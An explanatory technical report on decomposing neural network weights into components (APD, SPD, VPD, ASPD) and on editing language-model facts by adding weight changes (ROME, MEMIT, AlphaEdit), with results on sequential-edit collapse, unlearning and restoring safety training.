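1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an input.
2. Add up the k components with the largest contributions, and run the network with only those weights.
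3. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original network's.

Two more loss terms apply throughout. The first is the squared difference between the trained weights and the sum of all the components. The second penalises the singular values of the active components' matrices, which favours components that use few directions in few layers. Without the second term, the entire network could count as one component. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

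APD only checks the output with all the inactive components removed at once. It would therefore treat c and d as unneeded in the earlier example f = (a + c − d)x, although removing c alone changes the output.

### Random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three practical problems with APD. Every component takes as much memory as the original network, the results depend heavily on choosing the right k, and gradients are often poor estimates of what removing a component would do.

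Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each one responds to a single direction in the layer's input and adds to a single direction in its output. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for features in superposition. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into one larger component.

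Instead of fixing k, SPD trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). It then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can be anywhere between absent and whole. Two loss terms require the output to match the original, one with every matrix altered in this way and one with a single matrix altered at a time. A third term penalises high importance values, and a fourth requires the subcomponents to add up to the weights.

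SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD struggled with.

### Adversarial removal

Reducing subcomponents by random amounts can miss the combinations that change the output most. Suppose 10,000 idle subcomponents each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Reducing each by a random amount typically shifts the output by about 0.3, because the changes mostly cancel. Removing only the half that push it downwards raises it by 50.

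Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model in 2026, therefore searches for harmful combinations. An optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, and training changes the subcomponents and their importance values to reduce the resulting error. Random removal remains as a second loss term.

The researchers note that without such a requirement, one could invent a component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input alone, then add one last component to make the total equal the trained weights. Using one component per input would reproduce the network perfectly, but only as a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. Requiring the output to stay the same with any combination of the idle components present rules this out. It also means that explanations of two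 inputs can be combined, since the components needed for either input should together give the right output on both.

VPD adds a further penalty because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose a subcomponent contains two such mechanisms, each needed on a different 500 tokens. Splitting it in two does not reduce the ordinary importance penalty, because one of the two new subcomponents is still needed on every token where the original was. The new term multiplies a subcomponent's total importance s by log₂(1 + s). This gives 9,967 for one subcomponent needed 1,000 times but 8,969 in total for two needed 500 times each, so training favours the split.

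The table compares the loss terms of the three methods.

| Aim | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components add up to the weights | Penalty on the difference | Penalty on the difference | A remainder makes the sum exact, with a penalty on its size |
| Needed components reproduce the output | All the others removed together | Others reduced at random | Others reduced at random and adversarially |
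| Few components needed | Fixed number k | Penalty on importance | Penalty on importance |
| Each component simple | Penalty on singular values | Rank one by design | Rank one by design, with a penalty on frequent use |

VPD always treats the remainder in the first row as idle, so the network must also work without it.

VPD replaces SPD's small importance networks with one large transformer that reads the original network's activations at every layer. The dimensions in the paper imply that this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. At each position in a passage, it can also use the words that come later. A short list of needed subcomponents therefore leaves out much of the computation used to choose them.

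### Is weight linearity real?

Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, is unsure whether trained networks have the structure that these methods look for, which he calls weight linearity. It means that the weights are a sum of components, each sufficient to carry out its own mechanism. He considers this an unusual assumption.

He distinguishes it from mechanistic faithfulness, an idea he credits to Lucius Bushnaq. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful in this sense if removing any of its mechanisms corresponds to some possible change in the original network's weights. For mechanisms A, B and C, there must be weight vectors θ_AB, θ_A and so on for every selection of mechanisms. Weight linearity also requires these vectors to add up, so that

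θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

The right weights can exist for every selection of mechanisms without being sums of one component per mechanism. Suppose the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) serves three mechanisms, each with its own input, and only one input is nonzero at a time. Setting an input's weight to zero removes its mechanism, so the right weights exist for every selection. But each mechanism needs the threshold of 1 when it works alone, so adding the parameters of the three separate networks gives a threshold of 3 instead of 1.

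Bushnaq and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" differently in the VPD paper, to mean that any selection including the needed components reproduces the output. The shared threshold can satisfy this requirement if it counts as a fourth component needed on every input, which is how APD and SPD treat such constants.

### Three features in two dimensions

Heimersheim illustrates the problem with a matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5. Suppose a network uses these two dimensions to represent three features, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

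v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A natural decomposition gives each feature its own component, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which turns vᵢ into 5vᵢ as required. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The original matrix is 5I, but the three components add up to

5(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ) = 7.5 I

The total is too large because the features overlap, so each component also responds to the other two features.

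Multiplying each component by 2/3 corrects the sum, but each component then multiplies its own feature by only 3.33 instead of 5, and the other two must supply the rest. For the input v₁, those two components add (0.83, −1.44) and (0.83, 1.44). Removing both leaves an output of (3.33, 0) instead of (5, 0). Removing only the third component leaves (4.17, −1.44), which points 19 degrees away from the correct direction. All three components are therefore needed for each of the three features.

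One reply, which Heimersheim accepts, is that this matrix is a single component. Any 2 × 2 matrix that gives the right outputs for v₁ and v₂ must be 5I, so it also gives the right output for v₃. No setting of the weights removes the third feature alone, so the three-way split is not mechanistically faithful either. A single component is also the shorter description, because the matrix contains four numbers however many features pass through it, whereas one component per feature would mean 100 million components for 100 million features. One of the harder toy networks that SPD decomposed contains a matrix of this kind, an identity matrix acting on features in superposition.

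This reply makes the component claim harder to refute, since any matrix that is hard to split can count as one component. In the extreme case, the whole network is one component and the claim is trivially true. The claim should therefore be judged by how simple the components are and how few are needed for each input.

### Thresholds and circuits in superposition

Neurons with several inputs pose a more general difficulty. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with each input's weight as a separate component. When x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 0.5 and the second component has no effect. If x₂ rises to 0.4 while x₁ stays the same, the output is 0.9, and removing the second component lowers it to 0.5. Each input in effect shifts the threshold for the other. Heimersheim argues that removing some inputs would usually disrupt how a neuron responds to the rest, so a network's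 weights would have to be quite special for the components to work independently.

The argument doesn't rule out a decomposition, because both components can count as needed whenever both affect the output. But a real neuron may receive hundreds of inputs. If most components shift most thresholds significantly, nearly all of them will be needed on nearly every input, and the decomposition will explain little.

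Theoretical models of circuits in superposition describe a network that avoids this. A layer contains more small circuits than neurons, but each input uses only a few of them. The idle circuits still add small errors to the neurons they share with the active ones, but these errors are unrelated, so they mostly cancel. Removing a few idle circuits then changes only the noise. Heimersheim is optimistic about weight linearity if real networks work like this, but he knew of no trained network that did.

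Recovering the mechanisms of toy networks shows that APD and SPD can find additive parts when they exist, but not that ordinary networks have them. In the toy model of superposition and a hand-coded network from the APD and SPD papers, each weight belongs to exactly one component. Heimersheim finds these examples unsatisfactory because splitting a network is trivial when each neuron serves only one mechanism. The researchers had also built a network meant to compute more functions than it has neurons, but he says they now think it probably does not compute in superposition.

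### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had an importance above zero at each position in the text.

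The table shows next-token prediction loss with the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the network had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Weights present | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
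| Only the important subcomponents | 2.94 | 11.8% |

About 200 subcomponents per position reproduce much of the network's behaviour, but the thousands classed as unimportant still contribute something. If they had no effect, the last three losses would be the same. Instead, the loss rises from 2.72 to 2.94, which is comparable to going from a choice among 15 equally likely tokens to a choice among 19.

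In total, VPD uses fewer subcomponents than there are available dimensions. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition could split them into as many as 18,432 rank-one parts, and VPD uses about half that number. Some individual matrices may still have more subcomponents in use than dimensions, but the total does not suggest that the network has far more mechanisms than dimensions.

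Adversarial removal had a much larger effect. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered network therefore did worse on this measure than uniform guessing, even though the search could only reduce weights that VPD had marked as unimportant.

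On this evidence, the strict component claim fails for this decomposition, though a better decomposition of the same network may exist. The adversarial loss did help. In a control run without it, the network performed worse when the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely removed.

### Do different runs find the same parts?

If a network has one true set of components, repeated runs of VPD should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written to, 0.52 for those read from, and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 for the complete matrices before training. The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but they do not find the same set of components.

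The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about mechanistic faithfulness than about agreement between runs. A network can be a sum of idle and needed parts in more than one way, but if several decompositions are equally good, no single list of parts could be called the network's mechanisms.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace each MLP with a wider network whose units are rarely active. Larger transcoders often split one unit into several. Among units in small transcoders, 57.0% matched more than one unit in a version eight times larger, compared with 2.7% for VPD. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, but the best match between two VPD runs averages only about 0.48. Many VPD subcomponents may therefore have no match at all, so the low figure is weak evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

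Another comparison favours VPD more clearly. Some transcoders raised the language model's loss by only 0.18 when each received the original network's activations. Transcoders of this kind raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by the replacements in earlier layers. Keeping only VPD's important subcomponents in the MLPs raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. VPD's parts come from the original weights, so they do not depend on correcting one another's errors, as separately trained replacements can.

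### How much robustness to expect

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition needs to survive every possible removal of subcomponents. Circuits in superposition would behave like the 10,000 subcomponents above. Each idle circuit adds a little noise, and a search that keeps only the circuits whose noise points in one direction can build up a large error. Requiring perfect robustness would rule out a decomposition into these circuits, even though it describes the network well in almost every case.

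They therefore suggest judging robustness by the removals people would actually make. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology and want the network to behave normally on everything else. That selection is unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated input. If it did, the damage would probably be limited to a few inputs.

For the same reason, their evaluation uses one set of removal strengths for all 128 passages in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on any single passage. The large divergences therefore probably reflect some systematic faults in the decomposition. But the search adjusts tens of thousands of numbers to fit one batch, so it may also exploit noise that those passages share. Testing the same removals on new text would help separate the two explanations.

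Part of the failure may come from separately testing subcomponents that belong together, like c and d in f = (a + c − d)x. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its adversarial test can remove one member of such a group and keep the other. The researchers say they do not know how much this matters.

They are also unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of many inputs into one account of the network. They expect that better methods could make it substantially more robust.

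### Interactions between needed components

Knowing which components are needed does not explain how they work together. A neuron's output depends on the sum of its inputs, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on all the others that feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should discourage unnecessary interactions. For example, if a network used the same MLP to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to count forward through the months, interference between the two tasks would cause mistakes.

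In a preliminary study, they estimated how much pairs of subcomponents interact at the neurons of an MLP. Their score multiplies two quantities, both measured relative to the first subcomponent's overlap with itself:

- how strongly the two subcomponents connect to the same neurons
- how often both are needed, with large activations, at the same position

For example, if the first quantity is 0.5 and the second is 0.01, the score is 0.005. In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which the researchers think may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

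Low scores partly reflect sparse use. If two unrelated subcomponents are each needed at 2% of positions, one will be needed at only about 2% of the positions where the other is, so the second quantity will be about 0.02 however much the two would interact if active together. The score also leaves out subcomponents marked as unimportant, although the threshold argument is about whether removing these would change a neuron's response. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and note that it does not show how much an interaction affects the output.

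### Decomposition guided by activations

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), introduced in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026), scales to larger models by dropping some of these requirements. It learns a set of features from the network's activations and pairs each one with a rank-one weight component that is switched on when the feature is active. The active components must reproduce the output of the matrix being decomposed rather than that of the whole network.

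The researchers compared ASPD with their own runs of VPD on one matrix from each of three language models, using three tests. In the first, they gave another language model four text examples that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. The second test measures the average overlap between the tokens that activate two components, where lower is better. In the third, the researchers subtracted selected components from the real weights and measured how well the effect was confined to one intended feature. A value of 1 means the effect was confined no better than when removing random components.

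| Model | Odd one out: ASPD / VPD | Overlap: ASPD / VPD | Edit relative to random: ASPD / VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 3.1 / 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.44 | 2.7 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.18 | 6.7 / 0.9 |

VPD's components were close to meaningless on the two larger models. Training VPD to also reproduce the matrix's own output raised its score on the first test only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25 for Gemma and from 0.22 to 0.24 for Qwen. These results could mean that VPD is hard to train at this scale, or that the larger models have no simple decomposition of the kind it is designed to find.

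ASPD's success does not support the component claim, because its components do not have to add up to the weights or survive arbitrary removals. Training removes all the inactive components together, as in APD. A version of a transcoder, which also lacks these requirements, did well on the same tests and scored 0.60 on the first one for Qwen. Adding the two requirements to this transcoder generally made its results worse. Components can therefore be easy to interpret and useful for editing without being additive parts of the network.

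### Why merging is only indirect evidence

Successful merging suggests that some weight changes can be combined with little interference, which is part of what the component claim requires. If weight disentanglement holds, each task vector doesn't affect the network's output on the other tasks' inputs, much like an unneeded component. But a merge keeps all the pretrained weights, so it doesn't test whether the network still works without most of them. At an average position, keeping only VPD's important subcomponents removes about 98% of those in use, a far larger change than most fine-tuning makes.

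Merging experiments also test few combinations of task vectors. With eight task vectors, there are 128 ways to include or leave out the seven that a given input doesn't need. Most studies test only one or a few of these, often after tuning the coefficients so that the merged model performs well. Searching for the worst combination would test the component claim more closely.

Failed merges are no clearer as evidence, because two fine-tuning runs might change the same component in incompatible ways. Adding both changes would then ruin that component even though the original network splits cleanly into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of evidence more directly by applying VPD to the weight change from fine-tuning. This could show whether the change is a sum of separately removable parts, and comparing several changes might show whether the ones that merge badly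 alter the same parts.

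## Editing behaviour by adding to the weights

Developers sometimes want to change one thing in a trained language model, such as an outdated fact, without retraining it. One approach is to calculate a weight change for the new fact and add it to one or a few of the model's matrices.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) edits the second of the two weight matrices in one of a transformer's MLPs. It treats this matrix W as a memory that maps a key k (the activations entering it) to a value Wk. To change how the model completes "The president of the United States is", ROME takes the key k at the last token of "United States". It uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and changes W so that Wk = v.

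Many changes to W would do this. ROME picks the one that least alters the outputs for a sample of other keys, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. With r = v − Wk and C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the change is

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This rank-one matrix can only move the layer's output along r. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along input directions where the other keys are large. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the other keys are (1, 0) and (0, 3), and the output for k = (1, 1) should rise by 1. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the weights would do this but would also change the outputs for the other keys by 0.5 and 1.5. ROME's formula gives (0.9, 0.1), which changes those outputs by 0.9 and 0.3, so the total squared change falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

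For a fixed input, a layer's output is exactly linear in that layer's weights. The effects of two edits to the same matrix therefore add at that layer, though each edit can also change the outputs for keys it wasn't meant to affect. The later layers are nonlinear, and ROME accounts for this by running the whole model while it searches for the value vector v. But the search covers only a few prompts, and later edits can change how the rest of the network responds.

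### Many facts at once

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give a general form of its objective for one layer. If K holds the new keys and V their target values, the method minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖²

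The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the change in the outputs for the old keys. With R = V − WK, the solution is

Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂C)⁻¹

As λ₁ grows, the edits become exact, and for a single fact the formula becomes ROME's. As λ₂ grows, the outputs for all the old keys must stay the same, which is the idea behind a later method, *AlphaEdit* (2024).

### Edits that overwrite earlier ones

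New facts arrive over time, and adding each edit to an already edited model can undo earlier ones. Suppose a layer with one output starts with weights (0, 0). The first fact has the key (1, 0) and a target of 1, and the second has the key (0.8, 0.6) and a target of 0. With no old keys to protect, the first edit changes the weights to (1, 0). The second key then produces 0.8, and the smallest correction changes the weights to (0.36, −0.48). This fixes the second fact, but the first key now produces 0.36 instead of 1. Solving for both facts together gives weights of (1, −1.33), which produce both targets. The layer is linear, so the damage comes entirely from the overlap between the keys.

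According to Suresh and Hariharan, Gupta and colleagues (2024) described how a language model forgets gradually at first and then catastrophically as edits accumulate. Liu and colleagues reproduced the collapse by making 10,000 edits one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, and the model lost general language ability as well as the new facts.

Their own method gives the same result as solving for all the edits together, but without storing them all. It keeps a running total A = λ₁Σkkᵀ + λ₂C, which includes the newest key, and its update can be written as

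W ← W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

The equivalence requires keys and targets taken from the original model, so developers must keep a copy of its weights. It is guaranteed only if edits in one layer do not change the keys or targets in another.

The table shows the method's results on Qwen3-8B. The edits come from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true statements with false ones.

| Edits | New facts | Rephrased prompts | Other facts preserved | Sentiment test | MMLU (general knowledge) |
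|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 81.5% | 70.5% |

General skills barely changed, but scores for other facts were very low even after 1,000 edits. CounterFact tests other facts using subjects closely related to the edited ones, so the edits may spread to neighbouring facts while leaving broader skills intact. Low scores on such tests do not always mean damage, though. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, Liu and colleagues' edited model scored 37% to 38% for other facts, but three unedited models scored only 25% to 32% on a similar measure in Suresh and Hariharan's (2026) *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

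Liu and colleagues attribute collapse to growth in the weights. They prove that in the worst case, this growth is proportional to the number of edits t if a method ignores earlier edits, and to 1 + log t if it protects their keys. Solving for all the edits together keeps the growth below a fixed limit. The methods rank in the same order in the experiments, but the theorem does not explain the collapse. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, 1 + log t rises by only 19%, whereas the weights in one version of MEMIT suddenly grew much larger at around 6,000 edits. Liu and colleagues reply that the constants in the bound can grow with the weights, but the theorem assumes that these constants are fixed.

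### Protecting old facts with a null space

AlphaEdit restricts each change to the null space of K₀, which consists of the input directions that none of the sampled keys use. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this space, and let K_p hold the keys of earlier edits. The change is

Δ = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

Any sampled key k₀ satisfies Pk₀ = 0, so Δk₀ = 0 and the layer's output for that key stays the same. In practice, AlphaEdit also treats directions in which the keys have only small components as if those components were zero.

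Restricting edits to the null space can require a larger weight change. If only a tenth of a new key's length lies in that space, the smallest exact edit is ten times as large as it would be without the restriction. The larger edit still leaves the outputs for the sampled keys unchanged, but it can change the outputs for other keys.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.3% of edited facts, up from 7.8%. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so the guarantee for sampled keys does not protect the facts most similar to the edited ones.

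They then continued to 10,000 edits, beyond the original paper's limit of 3,000. The table shows how often each model ranked the new answer above the old one.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

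A model choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, so all four models seem to have lost the edits by 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, because to score 97.8% on all 10,000 edits it must have regained almost all of the first 5,000 while learning the rest. A measurement fault at 5,000 edits could also produce this pattern, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

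AlphaEdit works better on some kinds of model than others. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time, but Gemma 2 2B preferred it only 45.3% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's design breaks an assumption of linearity. Gemma normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the rest of the activations, so a change in the matrix no longer has a proportional effect. They did not test this by adapting the method to Gemma.

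### Letting the edited model write its own answers

Standard tests make editing look more successful than it is. They usually give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when scoring each new token, and they stop at the length of the correct answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the edited model a question with instructions, let it write its own answer until it stopped naturally, and had a second language model judge the result.

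The table compares the two kinds of test on Llama 3 8B, using questions that the model got wrong before editing. The last column shows the result of making 1,000 edits one after another. FT-M is a method based on fine-tuning.

| Method | One edit, standard test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
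| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |

Yang and colleagues found that edits succeeded an average of 38.5% of the time in realistic tests, compared with about 96% in standard tests. The 38.5% average covers six methods on Llama 2 7B, including two that store edits outside the original weights and did especially badly. ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%.

Much of the drop comes from what the model writes after the correct answer. In a separate test of ROME with instructions, success fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the output was allowed to end on its own. After the edit, models often gave the right name but then repeated it or added something false.

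MEMIT did better with larger batches of edits, and best with all 1,000 in a single batch. But no method exceeded 30% on Llama 3 8B in the batch experiments. The high scores that Liu and colleagues report for 10,000 edits might therefore fall considerably in a test like this.

Other recent results vary with the model and the method. *ALOE* (2026), which promotes a competing editor, reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their CounterFact edits on two Llama models in sequences of up to 1,301 edits. The edits survived on Qwen3-8B, but ROME preserved at most 20% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), Llama 3 8B largely kept its general skills over 30,000 edits with three editors that normalise their updates throughout the sequence, but those skills declined quickly with the other methods tested.

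Two studies of language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens found less damage, but they tested fewer edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that about 99% of edits held after 100 successive ROME updates. Performance on rephrased questions fell most within the first ten edits and then partly recovered. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no steady decline in general skill or fluency as MEMIT batches grew from 500 to 2,000 facts.

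### Forgetting a text and restoring safety training

To make a model forget a text, developers can fine-tune a copy of the model on that text and subtract the resulting task vector from the original weights. This assumes that further training moves the weights in the direction that originally stored the text, which can be false even in a linear model. Suppose f = wx starts at w = 0 and learns w = 1 from one example. Training on that example again leaves w unchanged because the error is already zero, so the task vector is zero and subtracting it removes nothing.

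Subtracting too much is also a problem. Ideally, the edited model behaves as if it had never seen the text. If it predicts the text much worse than unfamiliar writing, anyone can tell what the developers tried to remove. In earlier experiments, subtraction pushed CLIP's accuracy on digits below chance, and removing a Harry Potter book also damaged a model's recall of *Pride and Prejudice*. These results are reasons to check for both excessive subtraction and wider damage.

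Adding a weight change could restore safety training that later fine-tuning has weakened. The change, σ, would be the model's weights after safety training minus its weights before. The coefficient on σ matters even if scores change linearly with the weights. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 1.5, and safety training raises the score from 0 to 4 for harmful requests and from 0 to 1 for harmless ones that sound suspicious. Fine-tuning then lowers the score for harmful requests to 1 and leaves the score for harmless ones at 1. Adding σ again gives scores of 5 and 2, so the model refuses both kinds. Adding a quarter of σ gives 2 and 1.25, so the model refuses only the harmful ones.

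Averaging a safety-trained model with others dilutes σ like any other weight change, perhaps too much to preserve its refusals.

Even edits unrelated to safety can affect refusals. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Llama 3 8B's score stayed stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its ability to answer yes-or-no questions about a text collapsed at around the same point, so the edits probably damaged the whole model rather than its safety training in particular.

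### Editing a component by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition of a small language model to change how it completes emoticons. They wanted it to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by predicting "o" after an opening character such as a colon. These characters have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond mainly to the start of an emoticon, and chose one to edit. Written as uvᵀ, it reads from the direction v and writes to u. They kept v and replaced u with a vector that raises the score of "o". If e is the direction for "o" in the model's output matrix, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

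W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ

The minus sign before αe is needed because this subcomponent's reading, vᵀx, is negative when it responds to an emoticon. The constant α sets the strength of the edit.

The edit made "o" more likely where intended. Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed. They measured this on the 20 tokens before and after each place where the subcomponent mattered, and across the whole dataset. They compared the hand edit with LoRA fine-tuning on 10 or 947 examples, which trained the model to produce "o" and leave other predictions unchanged. Compared with the hand edit, the 10-example LoRA had a better trade-off between success and side effects on nearby tokens, but a worse one across the whole dataset. The 947-example LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit in both cases.

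They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons. They also measured success only where the chosen subcomponent was active, so the results do not show how many other emoticons the edit missed.

The hand edit has the same rank-one form as a ROME edit, but its input direction v comes from the decomposition rather than from one fact's key. The edit could succeed even though the decomposition fails under adversarial removal, because the edit only requires v to be selective for emoticons.

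### How much editing a model can take

A single edit usually has few side effects, and Yang and colleagues found that most answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after one. The risk depends on both how many further edits developers make and how they apply them. When Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. It still worked after that many when Suresh and Hariharan applied them in batches of 100. Where possible, developers should therefore collect edits and solve for them together from the original weights.

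Making each edit smaller does not prevent collapse. The four ways of trimming or shrinking calculated updates that Liu and colleagues tested delayed it by only a few hundred edits. The length of a change also does not reliably predict its side effects. In the ROME example, (0.5, 0.5) is shorter than (0.9, 0.1) but disturbs the other keys more. A sudden rise in the size of the edited weights is still a useful warning, because it coincided with the loss of both new facts and general skills.

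Developers should also retest earlier edits each time they add more. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20 facts, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as they added the others. A useful test would have the model write complete answers about old edits, new edits and closely related facts, and would compare its general skills and refusals with the original model's. Developers should run the same tests before reusing a weight change calculated for an earlier checkpoint, because useful directions can drift during training.
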